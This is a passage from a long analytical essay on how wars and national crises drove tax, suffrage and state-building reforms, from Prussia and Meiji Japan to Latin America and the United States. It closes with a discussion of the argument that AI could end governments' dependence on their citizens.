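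This is good evidence that sacrifice mattered separately from debt, although Tchaouchev does not rule out financial need as another cause. Sacrifice did not always help the left. Tchaouchev cites research that found that places in Germany with more war deaths voted more for the extreme right.

The bargain also depended on how much economic power the rich had. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin 2020) finds that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. It notes that the rich want lower taxes because they expect to lose wealth in a war. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert 2019) reports that countries with severe damage to buildings and machinery raised these taxes much less. In West Germany after 1945, politicians wanted the owners of capital to rebuild. Germans had sacrificed at least as much as the British, but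 capital was scarce in their country, which strengthened the position of those who owned it.

Top rates are an incomplete measure of how much a tax redistributes. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté reconstructed income tax payments across the whole population in Britain, Sweden and the United States. In the First World War, the British and American income taxes became more progressive, falling more heavily on high incomes relative to low ones. In the Second World War they became less progressive, because millions of ordinary earners now paid them and so funded much of the war. The taxes still reduced inequality more than before, because they raised much more money.

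Large government outlasted high taxes on the rich. In the countries Scheve and Stasavage studied, tax revenue rose from an average of 9 percent of output in 1900 to 20 percent in 1950 and later to 43 percent, while top rates rose until after the Second World War and then fell. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004. In the version of their analysis that controls for previous rates, a country keeps about 79 percent of its top rate from one five-year period to the next, other things being equal. A wartime increase would therefore shrink by half in about fifteen years unless something renewed it.

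Scheve and Stasavage think the decline in taxes on the rich was inevitable once the argument from wartime sacrifice stopped persuading people. They admit this does not explain exactly when taxes fell. It does help explain why the United States could cut taxes on the rich while fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, since most Americans had made no sacrifice that needed compensating.

### Votes as a promise to soldiers

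Taxes can come down again when the state no longer needs its soldiers. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that this is why some rulers gave soldiers the vote. A mass army is effective only if conscripts fight hard, and officers cannot watch all of them. The elite could promise to share its income with the soldiers after the war, but they may not believe it, because the elite would have a reason to stop paying once peace looked secure. If soldiers have the vote, they can secure the redistribution themselves.

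In the model, the elite cannot change the constitution during a war, so it promises to do so afterwards. It keeps the promise because another war is still likely, and citizens it had cheated would not fight in it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows when votes are necessary. Suppose the promised payments cost the elite 5 a year, and the chance of war within the next year is 20 percent just after a war and 2 percent once peace is well established. The elite will keep paying only while the payments cost less than its expected loss from having an army that won't fight, which is the chance of war multiplied by the loss from defeat.

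| Cost of defeat | Expected loss just after a war | Expected loss in settled peace | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.4 | No concession |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | Votes |
| 500 | 100 | 10 | Payments without votes |

If the elite would lose 20 from a defeat, paying soldiers is never worthwhile. If it would lose 500, it will keep paying even in a long peace, so soldiers can trust it without having the vote. Between these levels, the elite would pay at first and stop later, so only giving soldiers the vote would convince them. Democracy is therefore most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, and later Germany, developed a welfare state without becoming democratic.

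The model relies on votes being hard to take back, but a vote is a more durable promise than a pension only if elections survive. Italy removed the remaining restrictions on men's votes in 1919, and Mussolini had banned the opposition parties by the end of 1926. Germany's Weimar democracy lasted fourteen years.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the link between conscription and the right to vote with data on countries around the world since 1817. The data included only years in which some men still lacked the vote, with 1,371 observations and 47 extensions of the vote to poorer groups. Without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5 percent a year, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peace and 11.9 percent in war. Over a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about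 a 40 percent chance of extending the vote, compared with 9 percent over four years of peace.

They also checked whether the combination of conscription and war predicted women's suffrage, since states did not draft women in large numbers. It did not, which makes it less likely that war simply encouraged every kind of reform. But conscription had no measurable effect on transitions to democracy as a whole, and it did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina, Greece and Turkey all had conscript armies when their officers overthrew elected governments. Soldiers gained a specific right, but this did not necessarily make the government answerable to them in other ways.

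In Germany, all men owed military service and could vote in national elections. Bismarck gave them the vote first in the North German Confederation, after Prussia's war with Austria, and then throughout the new empire in 1871. But the emperor still chose the chancellor, so voters could not remove the government.

### Women's votes and other explanations

Many countries gave women the vote during or after the First World War. Ticchi and Vindigni think women gained it in return for their work in factories and other jobs that men had left. Ingesson and colleagues likewise consider war work the main reason British women gained the vote in 1918.

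The details of the British law fit this poorly. It gave the vote to all men over 21, and to some servicemen from 19, but only to women over 30 who met a property requirement or were married to men who did. Many women munitions workers were too young or too poor to qualify. Parliament rewarded soldiers and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years, but it did not apply the same principle to women's war work.

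Comparisons between countries raise further doubts. Ticchi and Vindigni list nine European countries that introduced universal suffrage during or soon after the world wars. Four of them (Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) were neutral in the First World War. French women did as much war work as British women, but the French Senate refused them the vote in 1922 and they did not get it until 1944. New Zealand, Australia and Finland had given women the vote before 1914.

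Long campaigns explain some of these cases better than war does. In the United States, women already had full voting rights in eleven states when the country entered the war in 1917. President Wilson then urged the Senate to approve a constitutional amendment for women's suffrage as a war measure. The war probably influenced when the amendment passed, but the movement behind it was almost seventy years old.

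Fear of revolution is another explanation. Earl Grey, the prime minister who enlarged the British electorate in 1832, reportedly said his purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a paper on whether automation threatens democracy, von Knebel (2026) quotes this remark but doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy.

Ingesson and colleagues test whether this fear or the bargain with soldiers better explains reform. If fear were the cause, reforms should follow soldiers' return home, when they are most dangerous to a government, and should be broadly democratic. Instead, they found only extensions of the vote, linked to war itself, and conclude that the bargain fits better. But they had only 47 extensions to study, so a few cases could change the result. German women gained the vote after a revolution that mutinous sailors had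 begun, and conservatives in neutral Sweden gave up their resistance to equal suffrage within weeks of that revolution.

Politicians also extend the vote to people they expect to support them. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives enlarged the electorate while competing with the Liberals, without conscription or a major war. In 1917 the Canadian government gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and those under 21. It also enfranchised soldiers' female relatives, who were likely to favor conscription, and disenfranchised many immigrants from enemy countries, who were unlikely to favor it. The government was rewarding service, but it was also trying to improve its chances in a difficult election.

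*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) proposes another motive for extending the vote. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax for weapons, so they may be willing to arm more heavily than the elite would. By letting them decide, the elite can make the country a more formidable opponent. On this theory, giving poorer citizens the vote helps the elite wage war and need not be a reward for sacrifice.

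These explanations can be true together. The evidence for a bargain is strongest for male conscripts, who risked their lives and were hard for the state to replace. It is weaker for women, whose war work may have helped suffrage campaigns that were already close to success.

### Who could bargain with the state

Citizens made most of these gains because they controlled what the state most lacked in a crisis. In the world wars, states often most needed soldiers and workers, who gained votes, benefits and higher taxes on the rich. In West Germany after 1945, the state most needed capital, and its owners were better able to resist such taxes.

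A state's need for its people was not enough to secure them political gains, because a state can sometimes take what it needs by force. The Soviet Union mobilized about as thoroughly as any country in the Second World War, but its people gained no competitive elections. Collective farmers had no general right to internal passports until 1974, which made it hard for them to leave their villages.

Scheve and Stasavage's results suggest that elections helped people turn sacrifice into policy. In the model that allows for permanent differences between countries, mass mobilization raised the top income tax rate by about 24 percentage points where elections were competitive and about 1 point where they were not. In the model based on previous tax rates, the increases were 16 and 11 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Dictatorships may therefore have taxed the rich in wartime too,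 but it is less clear that they did so because soldiers wanted it.

Colonial soldiers are an even clearer exception. More than a million Indians served in the First World War. Britain's 1919 reform gave the vote to about 5 million of India's roughly 250 million people and left the most important powers with British officials. That same year, the colonial government extended its wartime power to imprison people without trial. Britain needed Indian soldiers, but it could recruit from a vast population and pay men to enlist, so few were hard to replace.

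Black Americans had a similar experience. About a million served in the Second World War, yet Southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Ingesson and colleagues' data leave out both cases. The sample includes countries only after independence, and it omits the United States because all men there formally had the right to vote. Their estimate therefore describes how states treated men they already regarded as citizens, and would probably be lower if it included everyone who fought.

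France treated people within its colony of Senegal very differently during the First World War. It conscripted men across West Africa, and most remained colonial subjects without political rights. But the inhabitants of four coastal towns in Senegal had long elected a deputy to the French parliament. In 1914 they elected Blaise Diagne, who offered their military service on the same terms as Frenchmen's and obtained a law in 1916 confirming that they were French citizens.

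## Reform, improvisation and collapse in other mobilizations

The world wars drew in most of the great powers at once, so it is hard to tell how much each state's own choices mattered. Smaller emergencies allow closer comparisons. In the nineteenth century, Western navies threatened both Japan and China, and Chile and Peru, both rich in minerals, fought each other. Japan and Chile came out much stronger, while China and Peru were weakened.

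### Prussia after 1806

On October 14, 1806, French armies defeated Prussia in two battles, at Jena and Auerstedt. The peace treaty of 1807 forced Prussia to give up territory that was home to about half of its nine million people, and to support a French occupying force. The treaty also limited its army to 42,000 men, according to History of War's *General Gerhard Johann David von Scharnhorst, 1755-1813*. King Frederick William III then let a group of ministers and officers reform much of the state.

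| Reform | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of serfdom | 1807 | Lasted, but many peasants lost land |
| Elected town councils | 1808 | Lasted |
| Officer posts open to commoners | 1808 | Nobles still held most senior posts in 1860 |
| Universal military service | 1813–14 | Lasted until 1919 |
| Promise of a national parliament | 1810 and 1815 | Not kept until the revolution of 1848 |

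*Battle of Jena* (Soefje, 2025) shows that Prussian officers had proposed all of the army reforms before the defeat at Jena. The king had approved a modern general staff in 1803. In 1806 he also accepted divisions, which combined infantry, cavalry and artillery and could fight on their own, but by then the army had to reorganize while marching to war. Many officers saw no reason to copy the French, because Prussia had beaten them in almost every major engagement of the 1790s. The defeat refuted that argument and led to the removal of many opponents of reform from their posts. Soefje's evidence comes largely from officers' essays and memoranda, so it shows that the ideas were available, but the king might never have adopted most of them without a disaster.

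Even after the defeat at Jena, the king remained unwilling to create a national army. Nobles feared that commoners who fought for honor and country as they did might claim the same rights. Prussia introduced compulsory service, the reform that most increased the state's need for its people, only in 1813, seven years after Jena, when it joined Russia in a second war against Napoleon. It made compulsory service permanent a year later. The law still treated educated men differently from common people, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Law on the Introduction of Universal Military Service in Prussia*.

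The king of Prussia promised national representation in 1810, when he needed taxes, and again in May 1815, when Napoleon had returned from exile. By 1819 the reformers had lost power and their hope of representative institutions, according to the German journal APuZ (1960). This fits Ticchi and Vindigni's argument that rulers keep wartime promises only while another war seems likely. After 1815 the great powers of Europe did not fight one another for almost forty years.

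### Why Japan centralized and China did not

China seemed better prepared than Japan for the arrival of Western warships. It had a central bureaucracy that recruited officials by examination. In Japan, the shogun directly ruled only about 15 percent of the country, and some 260 lords had their own armies, taxes and laws.

American ships forced Japan to open its ports after 1853, and in 1868 an alliance of four domains overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, and by 1873 it had introduced conscription, public schooling and a national land tax. Farmers revolted, in some cases as many as 100,000. The government executed the leaders, but in 1877 it also cut the tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of the value of the land. That same year it crushed the last large samurai rebellion. Japan had changed the form of its state in about a decade, though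 its conscripts gained little explicit influence. Only about 1 percent of the population could vote in the first national election in 1890, and most men did not get the vote until 1925.

In China, the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 swept the south while Britain and France attacked the coast. The court let provincial officials raise their own armies and pay for them with the *lijin*, a new tax on goods in transit. These measures helped defeat the rebels, but the provinces kept much of the money and autonomy afterwards. From 1861 the government built arsenals, shipyards and language schools while leaving most other institutions alone. Officials had China's first working railway, which was 14.5 kilometers long, torn down in 1877 amid local unrest. After China lost a war to Japan in 1895, more of its leaders accepted the need for deeper reform, and the court began it in the early 1900s. The reforms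 included provincial assemblies, which helped bring down the dynasty in 1911–12 by declaring their provinces independent.

In *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) attribute the difference to each country's size and the number of fronts it had to defend. These matter because a government's power weakens with distance from its base. In a simplified version of their model with invented numbers, a government needs a strength of 10 at every threatened border, loses 1 for each unit of distance from its capital, and spends an amount equal to the square of its strength at the capital.

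If only one border is in danger, the government can put its capital there and pay 100, however large the country is. This resembles China before 1840, when the main threat came from the northern steppe and the capital was in the north. If two opposite borders are in danger, a single government has to put its capital in the middle. In a small country, where each border is 2 units away, it needs a strength of 12 and pays 144. Two separate governments, one at each border, would pay 200 between them, so one government is cheaper. In a large country, where each border is 8 units away, a single government needs a strength of 18 and pays 324, so two governments are cheaper.

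Sng and Moriguchi argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that China's size also affected taxation before the crisis. In their account, emperors could not closely monitor officials across such a large territory, so they kept taxes low to stop those officials from exploiting taxpayers.

The model explains why the same threat could unite one country and divide another, but Koyama and colleagues illustrate it with historical cases rather than test it statistically. In their account, the Taiping Rebellion also played a large part in moving money and armies to the provinces. China might have kept more central control if it had faced the Western navies without a civil war.

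Wenkai He has a different explanation in *Paths toward the modern fiscal state*. Japan's new government paid many of its early expenses with paper notes that people could not exchange for coin. To restore confidence in the currency, it had to collect more revenue centrally and learn which taxes worked. By the late 1880s, taxes backed the Bank of Japan's notes. China also experimented with paper notes, but on this account no credit crisis forced it to find such a solution. The two explanations are compatible, since a government must unite the country before it can use national taxes to rescue a national currency.

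### Reforms that strengthen and expedients that weaken

The *lijin* saved the government in the short run but weakened it later. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui distinguishes "self-strengthening reforms", which build up a state's own administration, from "self-weakening expedients", which depend on people who already control money or soldiers.

| What the state needs | Reform | Expedient |
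|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscript a national army | Hire mercenaries through military contractors |
| Money | Collect taxes and raise production | Borrow, or sell the right to collect taxes |
| Officials | Appoint people on merit | Sell offices |

Expedients work faster than reform because the contractor, lender or buyer already has what the state lacks, but they are hard to undo. French kings could not cancel the offices they had sold without paying large compensation, and lenders often demanded control of future taxes as security, which left less revenue for the next war.

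The kingdom of Qin, in ancient China, is Hui's main example of reform. Qin was weaker than its main rivals until 356 BC, when it began to grant land to all registered men, tax them heavily and conscript them. Its officials governed down to the village level. In the three centuries before these reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95, won 47 of those 51 and conquered every rival. Qin needed its people more than almost any state of its time, yet it gave them no say in government and punished evasion and desertion with torture and death. The dynasty collapsed in 206 BC after widespread revolts, although its successors kept much of its administration.

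No state in early modern Europe conquered its rivals as Qin did in China, partly because France and the Habsburgs relied on mercenaries and loans, and so could rarely defeat an enemy completely or hold what they conquered. Hui argues that the difference arose because European trade had expanded before the states became serious rivals, so rulers could turn to financiers and military contractors instead of building an administration.

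The distinction between reforms and expedients is useful but easier to apply in hindsight. Hui lists loans among the expedients, but Britain's reliable taxes made its debt a military advantage. Qin also did not win its wars through reform alone. It bribed enemy officials, broke agreements and killed defeated troops in large numbers, and Hui doubts that it could have conquered its rivals without such tactics.

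### Victory and defeat in Latin America

For a long time, scholars cited Latin America as evidence that a region with few large wars will have weak states. In the best-known version of this argument, *Blood and Debt* (2002), Miguel Centeno argued that Latin American wars were few and limited, and that governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties, so they never had to build the tax offices that European rulers needed. Neighbors were also unlikely to abolish a state that lost a war.

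Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back in*, replies that this describes the twentieth century better than the nineteenth. Between 1820 and 1914, Latin American states fought 8 international wars and European states fought 11. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average, compared with 6 in Europe, and killed a larger share of the population. Because the losing states survived, researchers can see what defeat did to them.

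Schenoni compares 18 countries from 1865 to 1913 with the equation

Y = λD + α + δ + ε

where Y is a country's railway mileage or revenue per head in a given year, and D is 1 in every year after it lost a war and 0 otherwise. The term α removes permanent differences between countries, δ removes changes that affected the whole region in the same year, and ε is the remaining error. The effect of defeat is λ.

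By this estimate, defeated countries had about 1,700 fewer miles of railway than they would otherwise have had, when the regional average was about 2,000. Schenoni reports that they collected 70 percent less revenue per head, but the coefficient of −0.533, on a logarithmic scale, implies about 41 percent less. After controls for exports, urbanization, the size of the army and other differences, the estimated losses shrink to about 390 miles of railway and 17 percent of revenue per head.

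A third version controls for each country's revenue in the previous year and gives a loss of only 2 percent. Schenoni treats this as a lower bound, but it measures the effect of a single year. In this version, about 87 percent of any loss carries over to the next year, so the losses would build up to roughly 16 percent, close to the estimate with controls.

These results rest on only five defeated countries and three wars, because Ecuador, the sixth country in the data that lost a war, lost it before the data begin. The data also begin during the Paraguayan War, so they include no peacetime years for Paraguay before its defeat. Baquero-Mendez and Gachet (2026) argue in *Victory, Institutions, and State Formation in Latin America* that the effects of war depended on institutions inherited from colonial rule. Schenoni's method removes differences in those institutions, along with other permanent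 differences between countries.

The histories of Peru and Chile make the political explanation more convincing. In the 1870s, Peru's government took the first national census, set up a central National Guard and reduced the power of local strongmen. When Chile declared war in 1879, Peru added taxes on income, property and sugar exports. After early defeats that year, Nicolás de Piérola, who had led three revolts, seized power and sold the national railways to foreign creditors. A later president made each of Peru's 18 departments responsible for collecting its own taxes.

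Chile also introduced an income tax during the war and borrowed heavily at home. The debt might have caused a financial crisis, but victory gave Chile control of the region's nitrate deposits, and lenders trusted it more. The state railway company later laid 2,000 miles of track in six years. Chileans fought a civil war in 1891 over the powers of the president and Congress, but neither side wanted a smaller state.

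Peru also lost the nitrates that Chile gained, so some of the difference in revenue came from territory rather than politics. Paraguay lost so many people that its state would probably have shrunk under any government. Victory also did not make governments more answerable to their people. Armies gained prestige and political power in the winning countries, and Brazil's army overthrew the monarchy in 1889.

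### The United States after June 1950

After the Second World War, the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to fewer than 1.5 million, and by 1948 it spent less than 4 percent of national output on defense. In April 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China, the secret policy paper NSC 68 recommended a large military build-up. President Harry Truman did not approve the money for it and still planned a defense budget of around $13 billion.

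North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. Many American officials saw the attack as a possible first step toward a general war with the Soviet Union, and Congress approved about $48 billion for defense that fiscal year. Defense spending rose from about 5 percent of output in 1950 to 14 percent in 1953. It was still about 10 percent in the late 1950s, and 2.5 million people were in uniform in 1960, so the limited war in Korea left the United States with a much larger permanent military than World War II had.

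The Defense Production Act of September 8, 1950, gave the president many of the economic powers the government had held in World War II. The government could make companies accept defense orders and fill them before others, and decide who received scarce materials. It could finance new plants through loans, loan guarantees and promises to buy their output. The law also covered requisitioning property, controlling prices, wages and credit, and settling labor disputes. Officials soon revived the wartime system of rationing metals.

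The law's history is an example of the kind of ratchet Higgs studied. By the summer of 1953 Congress had let the powers over requisition, prices, wages, credit and labor disputes lapse, but it has renewed the rest of the law more than fifty times. It also widened the definition of "national defense" to include energy, disaster relief and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents have since used the law in a pandemic and invoked it for AI.

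Other checks remained in place. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that the president had no authority to do so. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, argues that Americans' distrust of central power kept the Cold War state smaller than it might have been. Congress never introduced military training for all young men, for example, and private companies made most of the weapons.

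The Korean War probably sped up a military build-up more than it caused one, because the plan and the rivalry with the Soviet Union already existed. The rivalry also continued after the July 1953 armistice, so high spending in the late 1950s does not show that government stays large once a threat has passed. The war is still good evidence that a state can reorganize quickly without total mobilization. At most about 2 percent of Americans were in uniform, compared with nearly 9 percent in 1945, and civilian consumption continued to rise.

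### What successful reforms had in common

In all the successful cases, somebody had proposed the main changes before the emergency. Prussian officers had debated army reform for years, and the shogun's government had begun to build a modern navy before it fell. Vries, in *Averting a Great Divergence*, traces many foundations of Japan's later reforms to the shoguns' era. Japan also had existing Western models to draw on. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, notes that states outside Europe formed under strong external pressure and in far less time than European ones. But plans alone were not enough, since Peru had already begun its reforms when defeat undid them.

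Prussia's heavy defeat discredited generals who had resisted change. Peru also lost badly, but its reformers were in office and took the blame. A lost war therefore does not in itself favor reform or reaction, and the result may depend on who is governing when the war begins.

Lasting reform also required a central government that could collect the money itself. Japan's government could do this after 1871, but China's had to let the provinces raise the money. Finally, the threat had to last long enough. Prussia's king lost interest in a parliament once Napoleon was gone, while the Soviet threat kept American spending high for decades.

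These conditions come from cases that historians study because the outcomes were dramatic, which can make a common condition look decisive. Suppose 20 governments face a serious threat and 15 have plans for reform, but only 4 succeed, all with plans. A historian who studies only the 4 successes will find a plan every time, although 11 of the 15 governments with plans failed. It is also easy to reason in a circle by concluding that the opponents of reform must have been weak because the reforms passed.

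Comparisons of this kind most easily overlook states that disappeared. Few include Korea, Vietnam and the sultanate of Sulu, which faced foreign pressure in the same period as Japan and lost their independence. Schenoni makes a similar point about Europe, where conquerors eliminated so many losers that the long-term effects of defeat are hard to see. A fairer test would start with every state that faced a threat and follow what happened to each. Schenoni's study comes closest to this, but it includes only five defeated countries.

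## The case that AI changes what a crisis rewards

Every government described so far needed people to do its emergency work. Qin conscripted farmers, Germany made concessions to its unions, and Britain and the United States taxed tens of millions of wage earners. People did not always gain influence in return. Several researchers now argue that AI could end governments' dependence on them.

Their argument, applied to crises, has four premises. First, states have answered to their people partly because they needed them. Second, AI can replace people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Third, competition between states rewards those that replace people with AI. Fourth, a crisis speeds up the replacement and removes those who would object. Researchers have defended the first three premises at length, but the fourth is mostly an inference from how governments behaved in past emergencies.

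### Why states have needed their people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defense of the first three premises in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army. Democracies also depend on most people paying taxes and obeying laws without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. It is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

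The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from what voters want, or more to fear from a revolt. In a farming society, elite wealth is mostly land, which a popular government can divide among the peasants. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from public schools, because they need educated workers. Those workers live in cities, where they can organize, and a strike in one factory can stop production in many others.

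Full automation would reverse most of this. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, voters would have more reason to demand redistribution, and the investors paying for it would no longer get better workers in return. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force. Democracy would therefore threaten elites more, and they would face less risk in ending it.

History only partly supports the first premise. The Soviet Union could not have fought without its people, and Britain relied on Indian soldiers, yet neither group gained much say in government. Being needed therefore does not guarantee influence. The argument about AI depends on a different claim, that people rarely keep their influence over a state that does not need them. Most of the evidence for that claim comes from oil states.

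### What oil states suggest

Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded by AI might resemble oil states and others like them, which political scientists call rentier states. A rentier government has less reason to invest in its people's skills or listen to their demands, and it can use its revenue to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

But oil states vary a great deal. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that were very poor in the 1970s and later earned similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers, including Oman's, to win support by providing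 public services.

Norway escaped the problem in another way. It had been a stable democracy with competent officials for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In 2019 the economists Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies did not.

Some oil-rich states have treated their citizens well where institutions were strong or rulers feared a revolt. AI could weaken that fear, because a ruler with advanced AI might use machines to put down a revolt, while an oil-rich ruler still has to hire people. Oil-rich rulers also have some reason to develop their people's skills because oil runs out, whereas AI does not.

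However, AI may be less profitable than oil. Nobody can copy an oil field, but an AI company whose rivals sell nearly equal models cannot charge much for its own. The gains might go to the owners of chips and power plants, or to customers through lower prices. Rich countries are also far from depending on revenue from AI profits. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds provided only about 12 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

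### What AI could replace

An example shows how a government could come to depend less on its workers for revenue. Suppose it taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and AI cuts workers' share of all income from 60 percent to 20 percent. The table shows the revenue from every 100 units of income.

| | From labor | From capital | Total revenue | Labor's part of revenue |
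|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| After automation | 6 | 12 | 18 | 33% |
| After raising the capital tax to 22.5 percent | 6 | 18 | 24 | 25% |

Automation cuts this government's revenue from 24 percent of the economy to 18 percent. If the government makes up the loss by taxing capital more, it depends on workers even less. It could also wait for growth. If automation makes the economy a third larger, 18 percent of the new economy is as much money as 24 percent of the old one, and workers would supply only a third of it.

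Labor's share has never fallen nearly as far as it does in the example. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, cites estimates that it fell from about 64 to 58 percent of national income in the United States after the mid-1980s, and by 5 percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. The fall in the example is about seven times as large.

Labor's share of income is also an imperfect measure of how much a state needs its workers. If data centers cannot run without a few thousand electricians, their strike could stop much of the economy even if they earn a tiny part of its income. Automation would then concentrate workers' bargaining power in a few trades before removing it.

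Taxing what people buy would not make the government depend on them for money again if their income came from the government. A person who receives 100 in benefits and pays 20 of it back in sales tax still costs the state 80. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such payments would reverse the direction of influence, since people would depend on the government for their income.

Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders, and because they may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it harms the part of the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated weapons and surveillance to weaken both restraints. Boix thinks most dictators cannot tell sincere supporters from people who are pretending, and surveillance would help them do so. With better information, a dictator can arrest a few organizers instead of punishing whole groups, which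 takes fewer resources and provokes less anger.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 essay on citizens' leverage over their rulers, argues that a dictator is unlikely to command a wholly robotic army, because autonomous forces would still need supplies, maintenance and organization. But if a government needs fewer people to enforce its orders, fewer people can stop it by refusing to carry them out.

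Officials and judges also use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI officials would not build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience, which is part of their appeal to rulers. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI drafting and interpreting laws until the laws become so complex that people need AI to learn their rights. Elections could continue, but the winners would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

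### Why competition might reward the change

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that rely on people for defense and economic development could fall behind states that give more power to AI. They cite a 2024 article, *Anarchy as Architect*, in which Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If one country restricted AI to protect its citizens' influence and others did not, the strongest economies could end up in the countries where people had the least say.

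Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion by asking why democracies have done so well. Their economies have tended to grow faster, and by one estimate, becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent. They have won a large share of their wars. They have also been better at gathering information and correcting mistakes, while Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy efficiently. AI might erase each of these advantages. Automated weapons do not need loyal soldiers, and a dictator could use AI to process the amount of information that Soviet planners could not.

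The original size of these advantages is uncertain. Von Knebel notes that studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, and that democracies may win more wars because they avoid the ones they expect to lose. If democracy spread mainly for other reasons, such as the victory of the United States and its allies in 1945, losing these advantages would matter less.

Competition would directly reward states for automating, but that alone wouldn't put democracies at a disadvantage, because they can buy the same machines as dictatorships. Answering to the public becomes a handicap only if it makes a government spend money on its people instead of on competing, and if that spending no longer pays for itself.

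Suppose that two rival states have 100 units of resources each. One spends 20 on its people's health, education and incomes, and the other spends nothing. As long as the economy runs on human labor, this spending raises output by 30, so the first state has 110 left for war. Once machines do the work, the same spending raises output by only 5, which leaves 85. The first state's chance of winning a war then falls from 57 to 38 percent in the ratio version of Gennaioli and Voth's model, with the weight of money set at 3.

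A lead in AI could easily outweigh this handicap. If the first state started with 200 instead of 100 and spent the same amount on its people, it would win 86 percent of the time. Competition would therefore put the most pressure on generous states whose rivals were nearly as strong, and only if the two sides fought or expected to.

### Where a crisis comes in

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow process that does not require an emergency. They come closest to discussing one when they summarize the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea that many small harms from AI could build up until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Von Knebel writes that dictatorships could replace democracies "gradually (or suddenly)", but treats crises mainly as something democracies have handled well.

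Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to develop AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. States losing ground might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a partly automatic system for retaliating if a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders.

The rest of the fourth premise relies on analogy with earlier emergencies. In 1916 the German army was so short of workers that the unions could demand concessions. A government with capable machines could meet the same shortage by ordering more machines. Britain never enforced conscription in Ireland because too many people opposed it, but such opposition matters much less to a government that can fight without conscripts.

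A crisis could also weaken the people best placed to object. Officials who asked for more tests would seem to be delaying the country's defense, and a strike against automation might look disloyal. By the end of the emergency, workers would have lost their jobs to the new systems, and the suppliers would lobby to keep those systems in place, much as bondholders defended the taxes that paid for Britain's wars.

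The effect of a crisis depends on when it comes. If AI could do only part of the work, a war would probably make workers more valuable, as both world wars did. If governments had already replaced most of their workers and soldiers, there would be little replacement left for a crisis to speed up. The fourth premise therefore applies to the period between these two, when machines could do most of the work but people still did it. The more slowly governments and companies adopted AI, the longer this period would last.

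### Who would hold the scarce input

People who control what a state most lacks can bargain with it, as some soldiers and workers did in the world wars. An AI-driven war might create different shortages.

| Scarce input | Who controls it | How a government could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and ordinary workers | Millions of people | Conscription, but unwilling people work and fight badly |
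| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers and the owners of data centers | Taking over data centers at home, but not factories abroad |
| Electricity | Power companies and fuel suppliers | Rationing, as in earlier wars |
| AI models | A few developers | Ordering access or copying the models |
| Expert staff | Engineers and technicians | High pay or compulsion, but it is hard to check the quality of their work |

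Most of these inputs belong to a few companies, which might demand contracts, lower taxes or rules that keep out competitors in return for their help. But companies are easier to command than millions of people. Owning the Claude models gave Anthropic little protection against its own government, even in peacetime. In 2026 the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable systems, and within hours Anthropic disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

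Owners have more bargaining power if they can move their assets abroad. Boix expects digital know-how to be easy to use anywhere, which would limit what a government could take from the owners and make them less afraid of democracy. Von Knebel instead considers that computing power might be like oil, which stays where it is and has helped to keep dictators in power. Each view fits part of the industry, because a company can quickly copy a model to another country but cannot move a data center or its power supply.

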